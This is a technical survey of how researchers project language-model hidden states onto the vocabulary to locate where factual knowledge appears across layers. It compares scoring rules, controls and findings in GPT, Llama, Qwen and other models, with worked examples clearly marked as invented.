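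That space matters because most tokenisers have different tokens for a word with and without a leading space. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) notes that Llama 3 has a token for "llama" with the space but none without it. The paper uses whichever version of a word is more probable in each setting, which is usually the one with the space in the middle of a sentence, but the one without it after the plus sign in a sum like "a=b+c". Looking up the wrong version of "Apple" could make the answer seem absent when it is readable.

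*Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) adds up the probabilities of every token that could start the word. For "flower", these include "f", "fl" and "flow", with and without a leading space. *RomanLens* (2025) also counts synonyms. The sum doesn't depend on how the model splits the word into tokens, but it includes probability that belongs to other words starting with "f". Both papers compare languages, and the comparison fails if a word and its translation start the same way, so *Do Llamas Work in English?* drops pairs such as "photograph" and the French "photographier". A study of facts would similarly drop answers that share a first token with a plausible wrong answer.

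One can also score the whole answer. *TRACE* (2026) appends a candidate answer with tokens $v_1, \dots, v_m$ to the prompt and averages the log probabilities that the logit lens gives them in layer *l*:

$$s_l = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p_l(v_t)$$

Here $p_l(v_t)$ comes from the position that predicts $v_t$. Dividing by $m$ keeps long answers from scoring worse merely because they have more tokens. This score works from the final position onwards, where each answer token has a position that predicts it. The last subject token has only one hidden state, so there is no natural position at which to score the second token of "New Zealand".

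Many studies use only single-token answers, which makes the readings cleaner, but the results may not carry over to longer answers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens to follow correct answers through the layers of four models, reading each token at the position that predicts it. In Pythia-6.9B, single-token answers first appeared around layer 15, but the first token of a longer answer appeared only around layer 25. In three-token answers, the first, second and third tokens appeared around layers 27, 20 and 12, respectively.

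Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model has to predict the rest of a long answer before it can choose the first token. Another possible explanation is that longer answers are rarer names. Long answers did not need more layers than short ones when the model answered incorrectly. Whatever the cause, averaging over answers of different lengths can produce a figure that fits neither the long answers nor the short ones.

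Using a set of attributes makes the result less dependent on any one token. Geva and colleagues compile such sets from Wikipedia and count how many of the 50 top-scoring tokens belong to them. A high count shows that the hidden state has taken on information about the subject. However, the top tokens for a hidden state at "Beats Music" could include "streaming", "headphones" and "album" but not "Apple", so studying one particular fact also requires tracking its answer.

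### Probability, logit, rank or difference

Probability is the easiest score to explain, but it barely changes when the answer is far from the top. Suppose the answer has only one competitor, a token with a logit of 14. If the answer's logit rises from 2 to 6, its probability goes from 0.000006 to 0.0003, which is too small to see on a plot with a linear axis. An equal rise from 12 to 16 takes it from 0.12 to 0.88. A probability curve can therefore suggest that one late layer produced the answer when that layer only added the last few points to its logit.

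Logits show gradual gains and also reveal when a layer lowers a word's score below the average. But a word's logit can rise simply because logits are rising across the whole vocabulary, and logit scales differ between models. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore also use probabilities, which are easier to compare across models and show whether a word's score is rising relative to the others.

Rank doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, so it is easy to compare across layers, at least within one vocabulary. It is best plotted on a logarithmic axis, because on a linear one a move from 20,000 to 10,000 looks a thousand times as large as one from 20 to 10. A word's rank can get worse while its logit stays the same, if other words overtake it. This is likely in the late layers at the last subject token, where words such as "is" and "was" move up.

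The fourth option is to subtract a rival's logit from the answer's. For "Beats Music", the logit of "Apple" minus that of "Google" cancels whatever raises the names of technology companies in general. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* instead subtracts the highest logit of any other token:

$$M_l = z_l(\text{answer}) - \max_{v \neq \text{answer}} z_l(v)$$

This margin is positive when the answer ranks first. It makes sense at the final position, but at the last subject token the highest-scoring alternative is often a word like "is", which carries no information about the fact. A better comparison there is an alternative of the same type as the answer but unrelated to the subject.

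*Beyond Patching* (2026) also reports differences in probability, which are easier to compare across prompts because they always lie between −1 and 1. If a question has several valid answers, the paper adds up their probabilities first.

The choice of score can greatly affect the results of patching experiments. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 across all positions. When it swapped the subject for another, the ratio measuring the prominence of the last subject token was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference. A researcher who used only probability would have drawn a much stronger conclusion about that position.

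### From a curve to a layer range

The result so far is one score per layer for each fact. To report a location, one needs a rule that picks out layers, and different rules can pick very different ones. Here is an invented example. A 12-layer model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the answer has the following ranks in the projected hidden state at the last subject token:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
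|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 21,000 | 9,000 | 4,000 | 900 | 450 | 380 | 600 | 410 | 300 | 250 | 240 | 260 |

The top 1% of the vocabulary is rank 500 or better. Six reasonable rules give six different results:

| Rule | Layer |
|---|---|
| Largest fall in places (12,000) | 2 |
| Largest proportional fall (from 4,000 to 900) | 4 |
| First entry into the top 1% | 5 |
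| Entry into the top 1% without leaving it again | 8 |
| Best rank | 11 |
| First entry into the top 10 | none |

The threshold matters as much as the rule. First entry into the top 2% gives layer 4, while first entry into the top 0.5% gives layer 10. Ranges can also differ. Counting every layer that at least halves the rank gives layers 2 to 5, while counting from first entry into the top 1% to the best rank gives layers 5 to 11, so the two ranges share only layer 5.

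Each rule measures something different, so none of these results is wrong. First entry marks the layer where the answer first becomes readable, but it is also the rule most likely to give a false positive by chance. If a token's rank were random and independent in each layer, the token would reach the top 1% at least once in about 11% of cases with 12 layers, and in 38% with 48. Real ranks are similar in neighbouring layers, which usually lowers these figures, but deeper models still have more layers in which a token can reach the top 1% by chance.

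Requiring the answer to stay in the top 1% removes most of those hits. But at the last subject token, this rule can miss an answer that was readable for ten layers and then dropped out as the model shifted to predicting the next word. The steepest fall in rank is the closest measure of where the model adds the information, although it may instead mark a later layer that only makes existing information readable. The best rank often occurs in a late layer and may be only slightly better than the ranks at neighbouring layers, as it is here.

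Published studies use different rules. *RomanLens*, which looks for words in Latin script while a model writes in another script, uses a fixed probability of 0.1. *MicroLens* (2026) uses the median layer at which a word enters the top five. It gave Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer model, prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and looked for the state's name at the city's position in the prompt. The logit lens showed the state from layer 22, while another lens, the J-lens, showed it from about layer 7. The difference of about 15 layers came from the lens alone, because the rule, model and prompts were the same.

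Gupta and colleagues tried two rules on the same data, recording the first layer at which an answer token crossed a rank threshold and the last layer at which it did so. The results were qualitatively similar, with the first token of a long answer needing more layers than the later ones under both rules. Comparisons between groups of facts may therefore be fairly robust, even where the exact layer depends on the rule. However, the test was easy because the researchers followed tokens that the model went on to predict, and these necessarily end at or near rank 1. An answer at the last subject token may never reach any threshold.

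Averaging ranks across facts can also make sudden changes look gradual. Suppose that four invented facts each jump from rank 20,000 to rank 100 in a single layer, one in layer 3 and the others in layers 5, 8 and 11. The mean rank falls to 15,025, then to 10,050, 5,075 and finally 100, which on a plot looks like a gradual process spanning nine layers. The mean rank enters the top 1% in layer 11, together with the slowest fact, while the median rank enters in layer 8. Averaging the layers in which the individual facts enter the top 1% gives 6.75, but no fact changed in layer 6 or 7.

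It is therefore better to apply the rule to each fact and show the whole distribution of layers, along with the facts that never met the condition. If two more facts stayed outside the top 1% at every layer, the average entry layer would still be 6.75, and a reader would not know that it left out a third of the facts.

### Controls

A token's rank may fall for reasons unrelated to the fact. "Apple" might move up the ranking at the name of any company, or common words might move up in the middle layers whatever the subject. Three kinds of control help rule out these explanations.

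One is to follow the same answer at unrelated subjects, for instance "Apple" at "Toyota". This serves the same purpose as the matched prompts that Heimersheim and Nanda recommend for patching. The second subject should be of the same type and have about the same number of tokens, since a longer name may take longer to assemble. Invented names are also useful, because they show how far the sound of a name can raise an answer when the model knows nothing about that name. Saynova and colleagues took theirs from a name generator and checked that Wikidata, a public database of facts, had no entry with the same name.

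Another control is to follow a different token of similar frequency at the original subject. Frequency affects the readings, and the effect depends on the lens. Gupta and colleagues found that, with the logit lens, the early layers gave the most common tokens far less probability than the model's final output did, and that the gap shrank with depth. The probability of a common answer such as "London" could therefore rise through the layers at almost any subject. The tuned lens did not show this bias, and very common words dominated its early-layer predictions. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions in the first layer but 33% of the final ones. "Boston" would be a better control for "London" than a random token if the two have similar counts in a large body of text.

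The third is to shuffle the answers. Each subject gets the answer that belongs to another subject with the same relation, so "Beats Music" might be paired with the owner of a car maker. This keeps the overall set of answers the same and breaks only the link between subject and answer. Suppose the correct answers improve from rank 20,000 to rank 300, and the shuffled ones from 20,000 to 900. The correct answers have improved by a factor of 67 and the shuffled ones by a factor of 22, so only a factor of 3 is specific to the subject. The rest would come from the type of answer the relation requires. Relations with few possible answers need care, because shuffling citizenships, for example, may often give a person the right country.

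The same cut-off rule should apply to the controls and the real facts. If 60% of correct answers enter the top 1% by layer 8, this is strong evidence when only 5% of shuffled answers do too, but weak evidence when 50% do.

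## The last subject token: what layer-by-layer readings have found

When the hidden state at the last subject token is projected onto the vocabulary, words related to the subject rank higher in later layers. Geva and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 and GPT-J in 2023, and their account of how models recall facts is still the usual starting point. Later studies have used similar readings to explain wrong answers and to compare model families. The readings detect knowledge about the subject at this token, but often only many layers after it was added.

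### Subject enrichment in GPT-2 and GPT-J

Geva and colleagues built their sets of attributes automatically because people often disagree about whether two words are related. For each subject, they retrieved 100 paragraphs from English Wikipedia with BM25, a standard keyword-search algorithm. They kept only paragraphs with the subject's exact name in the text, page title or section title. This removed paragraphs about similar subjects, such as the 2004 Summer Olympics for "2020 Summer Olympics", and left about 58 paragraphs per subject for GPT-2. They then split these paragraphs into tokens and dropped duplicates, very common words and tokens shorter than three characters. The resulting set $A_s$ had about 1,150 tokens per subject for GPT-2 and 1,070 for GPT-J.

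If $T$ is the set of the 50 top-scoring tokens at some position and layer, then

$$\text{attributes rate} = \frac{|T \cap A_s|}{|T|} \times 100$$

An average set covers about 2.3% of GPT-2's vocabulary, so 50 tokens picked at random would score about 2%. At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers and came close to 50% in both models, each tested on about 1,200 facts. In the middle and upper layers, the rate was much higher at this token than at the first subject token, the token after the subject or the final position. For "Iron Man", the top tokens after layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, they included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok", so some of the projected tokens are only loosely related to the subject.

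Some of these words might come straight from the embeddings of the name's tokens. To check, the researchers projected the embeddings before any layer had changed them. The best token in each name averaged a rate of 19.3% in GPT-2 and 28.6% in GPT-J. The mean of all the name's embeddings scored only 4.1% and 11.5%. The embeddings therefore contribute, but most of the rise must come from the layers.

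*From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025), which reuses the attributes rate to study specialist vocabulary, notes that the original code normalises the hidden state only for the final layer. A jump between the last two points of the curve could therefore come from this difference in normalisation.

Comparing positions also doesn't show how many of the attributes are specific to the subject. "National", for example, is among GPT-J's top tokens for both Joe Montana, an American football player, and Mark Messier, an ice hockey player. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in the MLP outputs of five models. They projected each output with a fixed normalisation factor, then subtracted the average score of another subject's attributes from the average score of the subject's own. They excluded the answer itself from the attribute sets.

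With attributes from Wikipedia, the difference at the best layer before the last was between 0.19 and 0.33 logits in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. An advantage of 0.2 raises a word's weight in the softmax by about a fifth, which is modest for a single layer but can add up over many. In the largest GPT-2, where Geva and colleagues had found a rate close to 50%, the difference was only 0.04. The two results aren't directly comparable, because one concerns single MLP outputs and the other the accumulated hidden state. Still, some of GPT-2's high rate may come from words that would suit many subjects.

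### Early MLP layers as the source of the attributes

Geva and colleagues used their ten-layer knockouts to find which layers produce the enrichment, measuring the attributes rate after layer 40 of GPT-2. Removing early MLP outputs cut the rate by about 88% on average, so a rate of 50%, for example, would fall to 6%. Removing attention outputs in the same way cut it by less than 30%. They found a similar pattern in GPT-J and when they measured the rate at other layers.

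In each of the first 20 layers of GPT-2, they also took the 100 value vectors that contributed most to the MLP output at the subject and read each vector's top tokens. For Leonard Bernstein, the top tokens of one vector in layer 4 included "violin", "opera" and "composer". For Beats Music, those of a vector in layer 20 included "Apple", "iPod" and "software". The match was sometimes only approximate. For the English footballer Mark Walters, the top tokens of a vector in layer 10 included "midfielder" and "striker" but also "touchdowns" and "rebounds". The researchers picked these examples by hand and did not measure how common they are.

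The 88% figure is weak evidence because it is measured with the same projection whose results it is supposed to explain. When ten MLP outputs are missing, every later layer receives inputs unlike those in training. The hidden state after layer 40 may then no longer line up with the unembedding matrix, which would lower the attributes rate even if the model still encoded the attributes in another form. The knockout shows that the attributes can't be read by projection at layer 40 without the early MLP layers, but not that the model needs those layers to answer.

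Showing that requires looking at the model's output. Kukreja and colleagues cancelled early MLP outputs at the subject and found that the logit of the correct answer fell by between 3.10 and 5.46, depending on the model. Even the smallest drop makes the answer 22 times less likely relative to a token whose logit stays the same. The logit also fell when they replaced the outputs instead of cancelling them. They point out that both interventions affect everything an MLP layer writes, not just the attributes. Some of the drop could come from losing other information, such as how the tokens of the name fit together.

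*Too Late to Recall* (2025) also found that early MLP and attention layers at the subject mattered in every language model it tested, as did middle and late layers at the final position. In LLaVA models, which add image input to an existing language model, only the later site at the final position was active when a picture rather than a name identified the subject. The early processing at the subject was missing even though the underlying language model does it for text.

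### The three-step account of recall

To find out when information leaves the subject, Geva and colleagues stopped the final position from attending to chosen earlier positions, in windows of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and measured the probability of the answer. Unlike the 88% result, this experiment doesn't involve projection, so it provides independent evidence. Blocking the subject in the middle to upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45%. The effect of blocking the relation peaked in earlier layers than the effect of blocking the subject, whichever came first in the prompt.

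Part of the effect arose because blocking attention to the first token of a prompt harms the predictions of GPT-type models, whatever that token is. When the researchers did not block the first token, blocking the subject lowered the probability by up to 40% instead of 60%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the effect of blocking the relation shrank from about 20% to under 5%. The relation and subject still had separate peaks.

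The same method supports the usual focus on the last subject token. In GPT-2, blocking the final position's attention to the rest of the subject's name usually preserved the prediction, while blocking its attention to the last subject token typically reduced the prediction's probability by 50–100%.

These results show which layers move information out of the subject's tokens, not which layers computed it. If the final position collects information from those tokens in layer 30, an earlier layer must have put it in them, but that could have been layer 29 or layer 5.

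To see what the final position collects, the researchers projected each attention output at that position onto the vocabulary. They counted an "extraction event" whenever the top token was the model's answer. This happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of the facts in GPT-2 and 76.7% in GPT-J, compared with 31.3% and 41% for MLP outputs. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the figure for GPT-2's attention outputs to 30.2%.

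At these extraction events, the answer had rank 1 in the attention output but an average rank of 999.5 in the hidden state at the last subject token, so the attention layer did more than copy the subject's top word to the final position. It either selected the answer from many candidates or supplied part of the link between subject and answer itself. "Apple" therefore probably won't rank near the top at "Music", even in a model that is about to answer correctly. In GPT-2, the top 1% of the vocabulary ends at about rank 502, so an average of 999.5 falls outside it. But a few very poor ranks can dominate a mean, so the typical rank may have been much better.

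The researchers also tested whether extraction depends on enrichment. They took the subject's hidden states from an early point, such as the embeddings or layer 5, and fed them to all later attention layers in place of the current ones. This lowered the extraction rate by up to half. The same replacement at the other positions had less effect. The extraction rate was 0.05 with raw embeddings at the non-subject positions, but 0.59 with their hidden states after the first layer. The relation therefore seems to need much less processing than the subject.

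Geva and colleagues proposed a three-step account based on these experiments. Early MLP layers enrich the hidden state at the last subject token with many attributes. Information about the relation then moves to the final position. Finally, attention layers there use the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject.

Later work by Kukreja and colleagues found that a model can enrich a subject as usual and still become less likely to give the right answer. They put irrelevant sentences in front of factual prompts, which left the attribute signal at the subject almost unchanged across their dataset. Yet adding "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is", for example, lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. MLP outputs at the irrelevant words also favoured words associated with them, so enrichment is not limited to what the question is about. But the researchers found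 no comparable enrichment at the names in sentences like "John gave a drink to", where the model only had to work out who received the drink.

### The lag between computing and legibility

Geva and colleagues list the top tokens for Mark Messier at several depths in GPT-2. After layer 25, they include "Jr", "Sr", "era" and "Architects", but nothing about ice hockey. After layer 35, "Hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers" are near the top. The list for "iPod Classic" lacks "iPod" after layer 25 but includes it after layer 35. Yet for Brett Hull, another hockey player, a value vector in layer 4 already promoted "Hockey" and "NHL". The averages are consistent with these individual examples. Removing early MLP layers did the most damage, while the attributes rate was highest in the upper half of the network.

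There are two plausible reasons for the delay. One is that small updates add up across layers. The attributes rate counts only the top 50 tokens, so it doesn't change when early layers lift "hockey" from rank 20,000 to rank 200, but it rises when a later layer lifts the word from 200 to 40. The other is that early MLP layers write information in a form that the unembedding matrix can't decode, and later layers convert it into scores for words. Tracking the ranks of all attributes, instead of counting those in the top 50, could partly separate these explanations. The ranks should improve from the early layers on if the updates add up, but stay poor and then improve quickly if later layers convert the information.

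Projecting single MLP outputs avoids accumulation but does not remove the lag. Kukreja and colleagues studied four larger models with 28 or 32 layers. Excluding the last layer, the MLP outputs in these models favoured the subject's attributes most strongly between layers 21 and 30. The signal was often stronger still in the last layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.23 in layer 30 and 1.37 in the last layer. However, the interventions that lowered the answer's logit by at least 3.10 were on early layers. Anyone who used the projected scores to find the MLP layers behind an answer would have searched the late layers and missed these early ones.

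The late signal may not be necessary for answering. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* tests this on 2,000 facts per model in Llama 3.1 8B and the 36-layer Qwen3 8B. The researchers copied the subject's hidden states from one layer into every later layer, so that the model could not process the subject any further. On average, the earliest layer at which they could do this without changing the correct answer was 4.6 in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, although some facts needed 15 or even 20 layers.

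In Llama 3.1 8B, the subject is usually ready after about five layers, while the MLP outputs at the subject show its attributes most clearly from layer 30 onwards. The two studies used different facts, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 25 layers. The late attributes may have more to do with predicting the words that follow the subject's name than with answering the question. The layer where attributes become readable is better treated as the latest layer where the computation could have happened than as its location.

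The freezing experiment doesn't locate subject processing in a single continuous block of layers either. The researchers searched for the smallest sets of layers that could process the subject and still produce the answer. About a third of these sets in Llama and 79% in Qwen skipped at least one layer. For more than 80% of facts in both models, they also found a second set of layers that worked. These alternatives ended later, on average at layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. As the paper acknowledges, we don't know whether the model uses them when nobody intervenes.

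The subject's final state was often not enough for the model to answer correctly. When the researchers gave the later layers the right subject's state but filled all the earlier layers with states from a different subject, Llama failed to give the correct answer for 44.5% of facts and Qwen for 56%. In the three-step account, early layers finish preparing the subject before attention reads it. These failures suggest that other positions often read the subject before that preparation is finished.

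### Sorting wrong answers by what the subject's MLP layers promote

A model that names the wrong country for a city may lack useful information about the city, or it may have the right country available but fail to select it. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) used vocabulary projection to tell these cases apart. They tested Llama-2 7B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on about 80,000 fill-in prompts from ParaRel, a dataset of paraphrased factual statements. Each prompt had one correct answer, which began with a capital letter, and the researchers considered only capitalised tokens as predictions.

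At the last subject token $s$, they projected the MLP output of each layer and read off the score of the correct answer $o$:

$$I^{l}(o) = u_o \cdot \mathrm{LayerNorm}(m_s^{l})$$

They then ranked the answer among all tokens at each layer and kept its best rank. If that rank was in the top 1% of the vocabulary (a cut-off of rank 320 for Llama-2 and 502 for the other two models), they concluded that the model had retrieved the answer. The vast majority of the facts that the models answered correctly passed this test.

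The researchers split the wrong answers by the same test. If the correct answer never reached the top 1%, they called the error an enrichment hallucination, meaning that the MLP layers had not supplied enough knowledge about the subject. If it did reach the top 1%, they called the error an extraction hallucination, meaning that the attention layers had failed to select it. Most errors in Llama-2 and Pythia were extraction hallucinations, while most in GPT-J were enrichment hallucinations.

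The cut-off is more lenient than it looks. A token with random, independent ranks would pass in $1 - 0.99^{32} = 27.5\%$ of cases with 32 layers, and in 24.5% with GPT-J's 28. To see how much this could matter, suppose that a share $f$ of the errors involved real retrieval and always passed, and that the rest passed at the chance rate $c$. The observed share would be

$$p = f + (1 - f)\,c$$

Solving for $f$ gives the last column below.

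| Model | Accuracy | Missing enrichment (% of errors) | Failed extraction (% of errors) | Failed extraction after removing chance passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% | 70% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% | 58% |
| GPT-J | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% | 11% |

The models still differ, but two thirds of GPT-J's extraction failures could be due to chance. The true correction might be smaller, since ranks in neighbouring layers are similar, or larger, since country names could rise in rank at any city's name, whether or not the model knows where the city is. Testing a control token, such as a wrong but equally common country, would settle this.

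Taking the best rank across layers also discards which layer it came from. An answer that appears only in layer 31 counts as retrieved, even though the model may no longer use information at the subject position by then. Yu and colleagues do plot average scores by layer. The answer's score rises in early and middle MLP layers for correct predictions and extraction failures, but much less for enrichment failures. However, they had sorted the errors by ranks based on the same scores, so some difference between the two kinds of error was inevitable.

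Their patching experiment is a better test because it measures the model's output. They added random noise to the subject's embeddings and kept the cases where the noise moved the model towards the correct answer. They then swapped individual vectors between the noisy run and the original one and measured how the odds of the wrong answer against the correct one changed. The most influential vectors were the outputs of lower MLP layers at the subject for enrichment failures, and the outputs of upper attention layers at the final position for extraction failures. This supports the idea that the two groups fail in different places.

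The experiment has some weaknesses. The paper describes the direction of the exchange in two incompatible ways. Its rule for keeping a noisy run also allows cases where the wrong answer is still up to 2.7 times as likely as the correct one. Random noise can't add a fact that the model hasn't stored, so in the enrichment group it may have only weakened the link between the subject and the wrong answer.

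The groups also differed in ways that don't depend on projecting MLP outputs. On average, 86% of noise samples failed to correct an enrichment failure, compared with 45% for an extraction failure. This makes sense if the model is already close to the right answer in extraction failures. The embeddings of the subject and the correct answer were also more similar for extraction failures, with an average dot product of 1.17 against 0.47. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of stronger association, but it could also mean that some answers rank high because they resemble the subject's name, not because an MLP layer retrieved them. Yu and colleagues also report that models were less certain when enrichment was missing, although their figures show slightly higher entropy, and so less certainty, for extraction failures.

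*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reaches a similar distinction without using the vocabulary. For each MLP layer, it measures how closely the input to the second weight matrix aligns with the directions that the matrix amplifies most. In early layers, the alignment was stronger when the model answered correctly or made an error based on something it associated with the subject than when its error was unconnected to any such knowledge. The MLP outputs were also larger in the first two cases. This measure needs no answer token or rank cut-off, so it avoids the problem of chance passes.

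### Differences between model families

The evidence for early MLP layers first came from GPT-type models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* extended the comparison to 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts that the models answered correctly. The researchers zeroed the MLP or attention outputs at the last subject token, five consecutive layers at a time, then counted how many of the top 50 tokens were related to the subject.

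They replaced the attributes rate with an "objects rate", which also counts tokens close in meaning to a word on the subject's list. A token is close enough if its similarity to any listed word is at least 0.7 according to Sentence-BERT, a model that represents the meaning of text as a vector. For example, "fight" is close enough to "combat" (0.71), but "movie" is not close enough to "cinema" (0.68). The objects rate includes synonyms that exact matching misses. But a long list contains many words that a token could resemble, so the absolute rates aren't comparable with those of Geva and colleagues.

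Removing early MLP outputs sharply lowered the objects rate in most GPT models and in Llama-3.1-8B, while removing early attention outputs did so in most Qwen models. The DeepSeek models in the study are Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its R1 model, and they mostly behaved like the models they came from. The Llama-8B version depended on early MLP layers, and the Qwen-14B version depended on both early MLP and early attention layers. The Qwen-7B version gave inconsistent results.

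Two other tests in the same paper give conflicting results for Qwen. Both are forms of causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject's embeddings and then restores selected vectors. In the restoration test, the researchers restored the output of one type of layer. In the severing test, they restored the hidden state but kept either the attention or the MLP outputs at their noisy values, then measured how much of the recovery disappeared. The table gives the severing results for the layers where each model's effects were most concentrated.

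| Model | Layers favoured by restoration | Recovery lost by severing attention | Recovery lost by severing MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | early MLP | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | early MLP | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | early attention | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | early attention | none | 84% |

For the two Qwen-based models, restoration suggests that attention plays the larger role, yet severing attention does almost no harm. The researchers conclude that severing underestimates attention's role, because information can bypass a severed attention layer. They consider the knockouts more reliable, and the knockout results agree with restoration.

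Another explanation is that early attention layers may collect information that MLP layers then use. Restoring a clean attention output would give the MLP layers that information, and the answer would return. Once the hidden state has been restored, it already contains what attention collected, so severing attention has little effect, while severing the MLP layers still interrupts the process. Both test results would then be correct, and MLP layers would be as essential in Qwen as in other models.

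Other work provides some evidence for this. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Restoring only the first layer's attention output gave a recovery score of 0.238, restoring only the next eight MLP layers gave 0.781, and restoring both gave 0.943. Kukreja and colleagues lowered the answer's logit by cancelling early MLP outputs in models including Qwen2.5-7B, so the MLP layers clearly matter in at least one Qwen model.

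Collecting the earlier tokens of the subject's name can't fully explain why early attention matters more in the Qwen-based models than in the GPT models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* repeated the restoration test with 100 prompts whose subjects were single tokens, and the difference remained. In all the models, the token right after the subject also became more important than it had been with longer names. A study that reads only the last subject token may therefore miss more of the processing when names are short.

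The researchers also looked for an architectural feature that would predict which kind of layer matters, but found none. Llama-3.1-8B depends on early MLP layers and Qwen2.5-14B on early attention, even though the two models have MLP layers of similar width and the same type of attention. The number of attention heads and the vocabulary size didn't explain the pattern either. Even models from the same release can differ. Llama-3.2-1B depended on early MLP layers, whereas removing early attention outputs from Llama-3.2-3B lowered the objects rate, although restoration had shown no clear role for attention there.

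## The final position: where the answer itself appears

With the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", projecting the hidden state at "Music" shows whether the model has linked the name to Apple, while projecting the hidden state at "by" shows whether it is about to output "Apple". Projections at the final position usually point to later layers, since the model can't predict the answer there until attention has brought over information from the subject.

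Most of the network's layers can lie between the one where the subject is ready and the one where the answer appears at the final position. In the freezing experiment described above, the subject was usually ready after about five of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers. In the closely related Llama 3 8B, Gupta and colleagues found that correct single-token answers first appeared at the final position around layer 20. For Llama 3.1 8B, *MechLens* (Gao, 2026) puts the average at layer 29.4. These figures come from different facts and methods, but using the final position to locate where the model processes the subject would place it 15 to 25 layers too late.

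### The factual emergence point

Gao uses the logit lens to track the first token of the correct answer. The factual emergence point is the earliest layer $l$ at which this token $a$ ranks among the top $k$:

$$L_{\text{FEP}} = \min\{\,l : \mathrm{rank}_l(a) \le k\,\}$$

The main results use $k = 10$. If the token never enters the top ten before the last layer, Gao assigns it to the last layer. The 817 questions come from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. All the models in the table are base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions.

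| Model | Layers | Mean emergence point | Answers assigned to the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 30.8 | 93.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 28 | 27.4 | 89.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 27.3 | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 46.0 | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 29.4 | 71.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 26.3 | 27.1% |

Gao's main reported range is 26.8% to 93.4%, with a slightly different figure for Mistral. The paper calls this pattern "late crystallization" and concludes that facts remain implicit in the hidden state until the final layers abruptly turn them into predictions.

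Raising $k$ increases the share of correct answers that appear before the last layer, but most still do not. In Qwen2.5-7B, no correct answer ranked first at any earlier layer, and with $k = 100$, 64.7% still did not reach the top 100 at any of those layers.

Gao repeated the measurement in Qwen2.5-7B with the tuned lens and assigned 85.7% of answers to the last layer, almost the same share as before. However, only 74.9% of answers had the same emergence point under both lenses, so at least 11% of all answers were late under the logit lens but early under the tuned lens, and about as many were the reverse. This means that at least three quarters of the answers that were early under the tuned lens were late under the logit lens.

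The mean emergence point was layer 27.3 under the logit lens and 25.1 under the tuned lens, though the share of answers emerging at the last layer hardly changed. The answers that emerged before the last layer must therefore have averaged about layer 23 under the logit lens and about layer 8 under the tuned lens. Very common words dominate the tuned lens's early readings, so some of these answers may appear early only because they begin with a common word.

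### What the last layer's share includes

The definition assigns an answer to the last layer both when it enters the top ten there and when it never enters because the model was about to output something else. The 85.9% for Qwen2.5-7B therefore combines facts that the model recalls late with facts that it doesn't recall.

The second group is probably large. When Gao compared the probabilities of the listed answer options, Qwen2.5-7B gave the correct one the highest probability for only 22.15% of the questions, or 181 of 817. Llama and Mistral did slightly worse. In Qwen2.5-7B, 115 correct answers entered the top ten before the last layer. The paper's appendices don't separate the results by correctness, so the share of the model's correct answers that were late could be anywhere from about 36%, if all 115 belonged to the 181 questions it got right, to 100%, if none did. This range is approximate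 because ranking the correct answer above the other options is easier than producing it unprompted.

A control task in the same paper shows how much this matters. Gao applied the measure to sentiment classification, which involves labeling sentences as positive or negative. Only 0.5% of answers were late in Qwen2.5-7B and 2.0% in Mistral-7B, but 100% were late in Pythia and Gemma. Gao leaves Pythia and Gemma out of the comparison because they can't do the task without examples. That is reasonable, but their results show that a model can score 100% simply because it can't answer. Many TruthfulQA answers could be late for the same reason.

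Tracking only the first token is also a problem because TruthfulQA's reference answers are often whole sentences. These may start with "The" or "No", and the rank of such a word reveals little about whether the model knows the fact. Gao checked 100 answers and found that later tokens emerged, on average, within half a layer of the first. But this would also happen if the rule assigned most tokens to the last layer by default.

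The model may also lead up to its answer instead of starting with it. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found that base models often do this when the prompt contains no worked examples, so the answer is not the next token. They therefore put three examples in every prompt. In their eight main models, the first token generated was then the start of an accepted answer for at least 96% of correct answers. In a pilot by Gao, the share of late answers fell from 85.9% to 37.3% in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. This may be partly because that version is more likely to start with the answer, although the extra training could also have changed when the model selects it.

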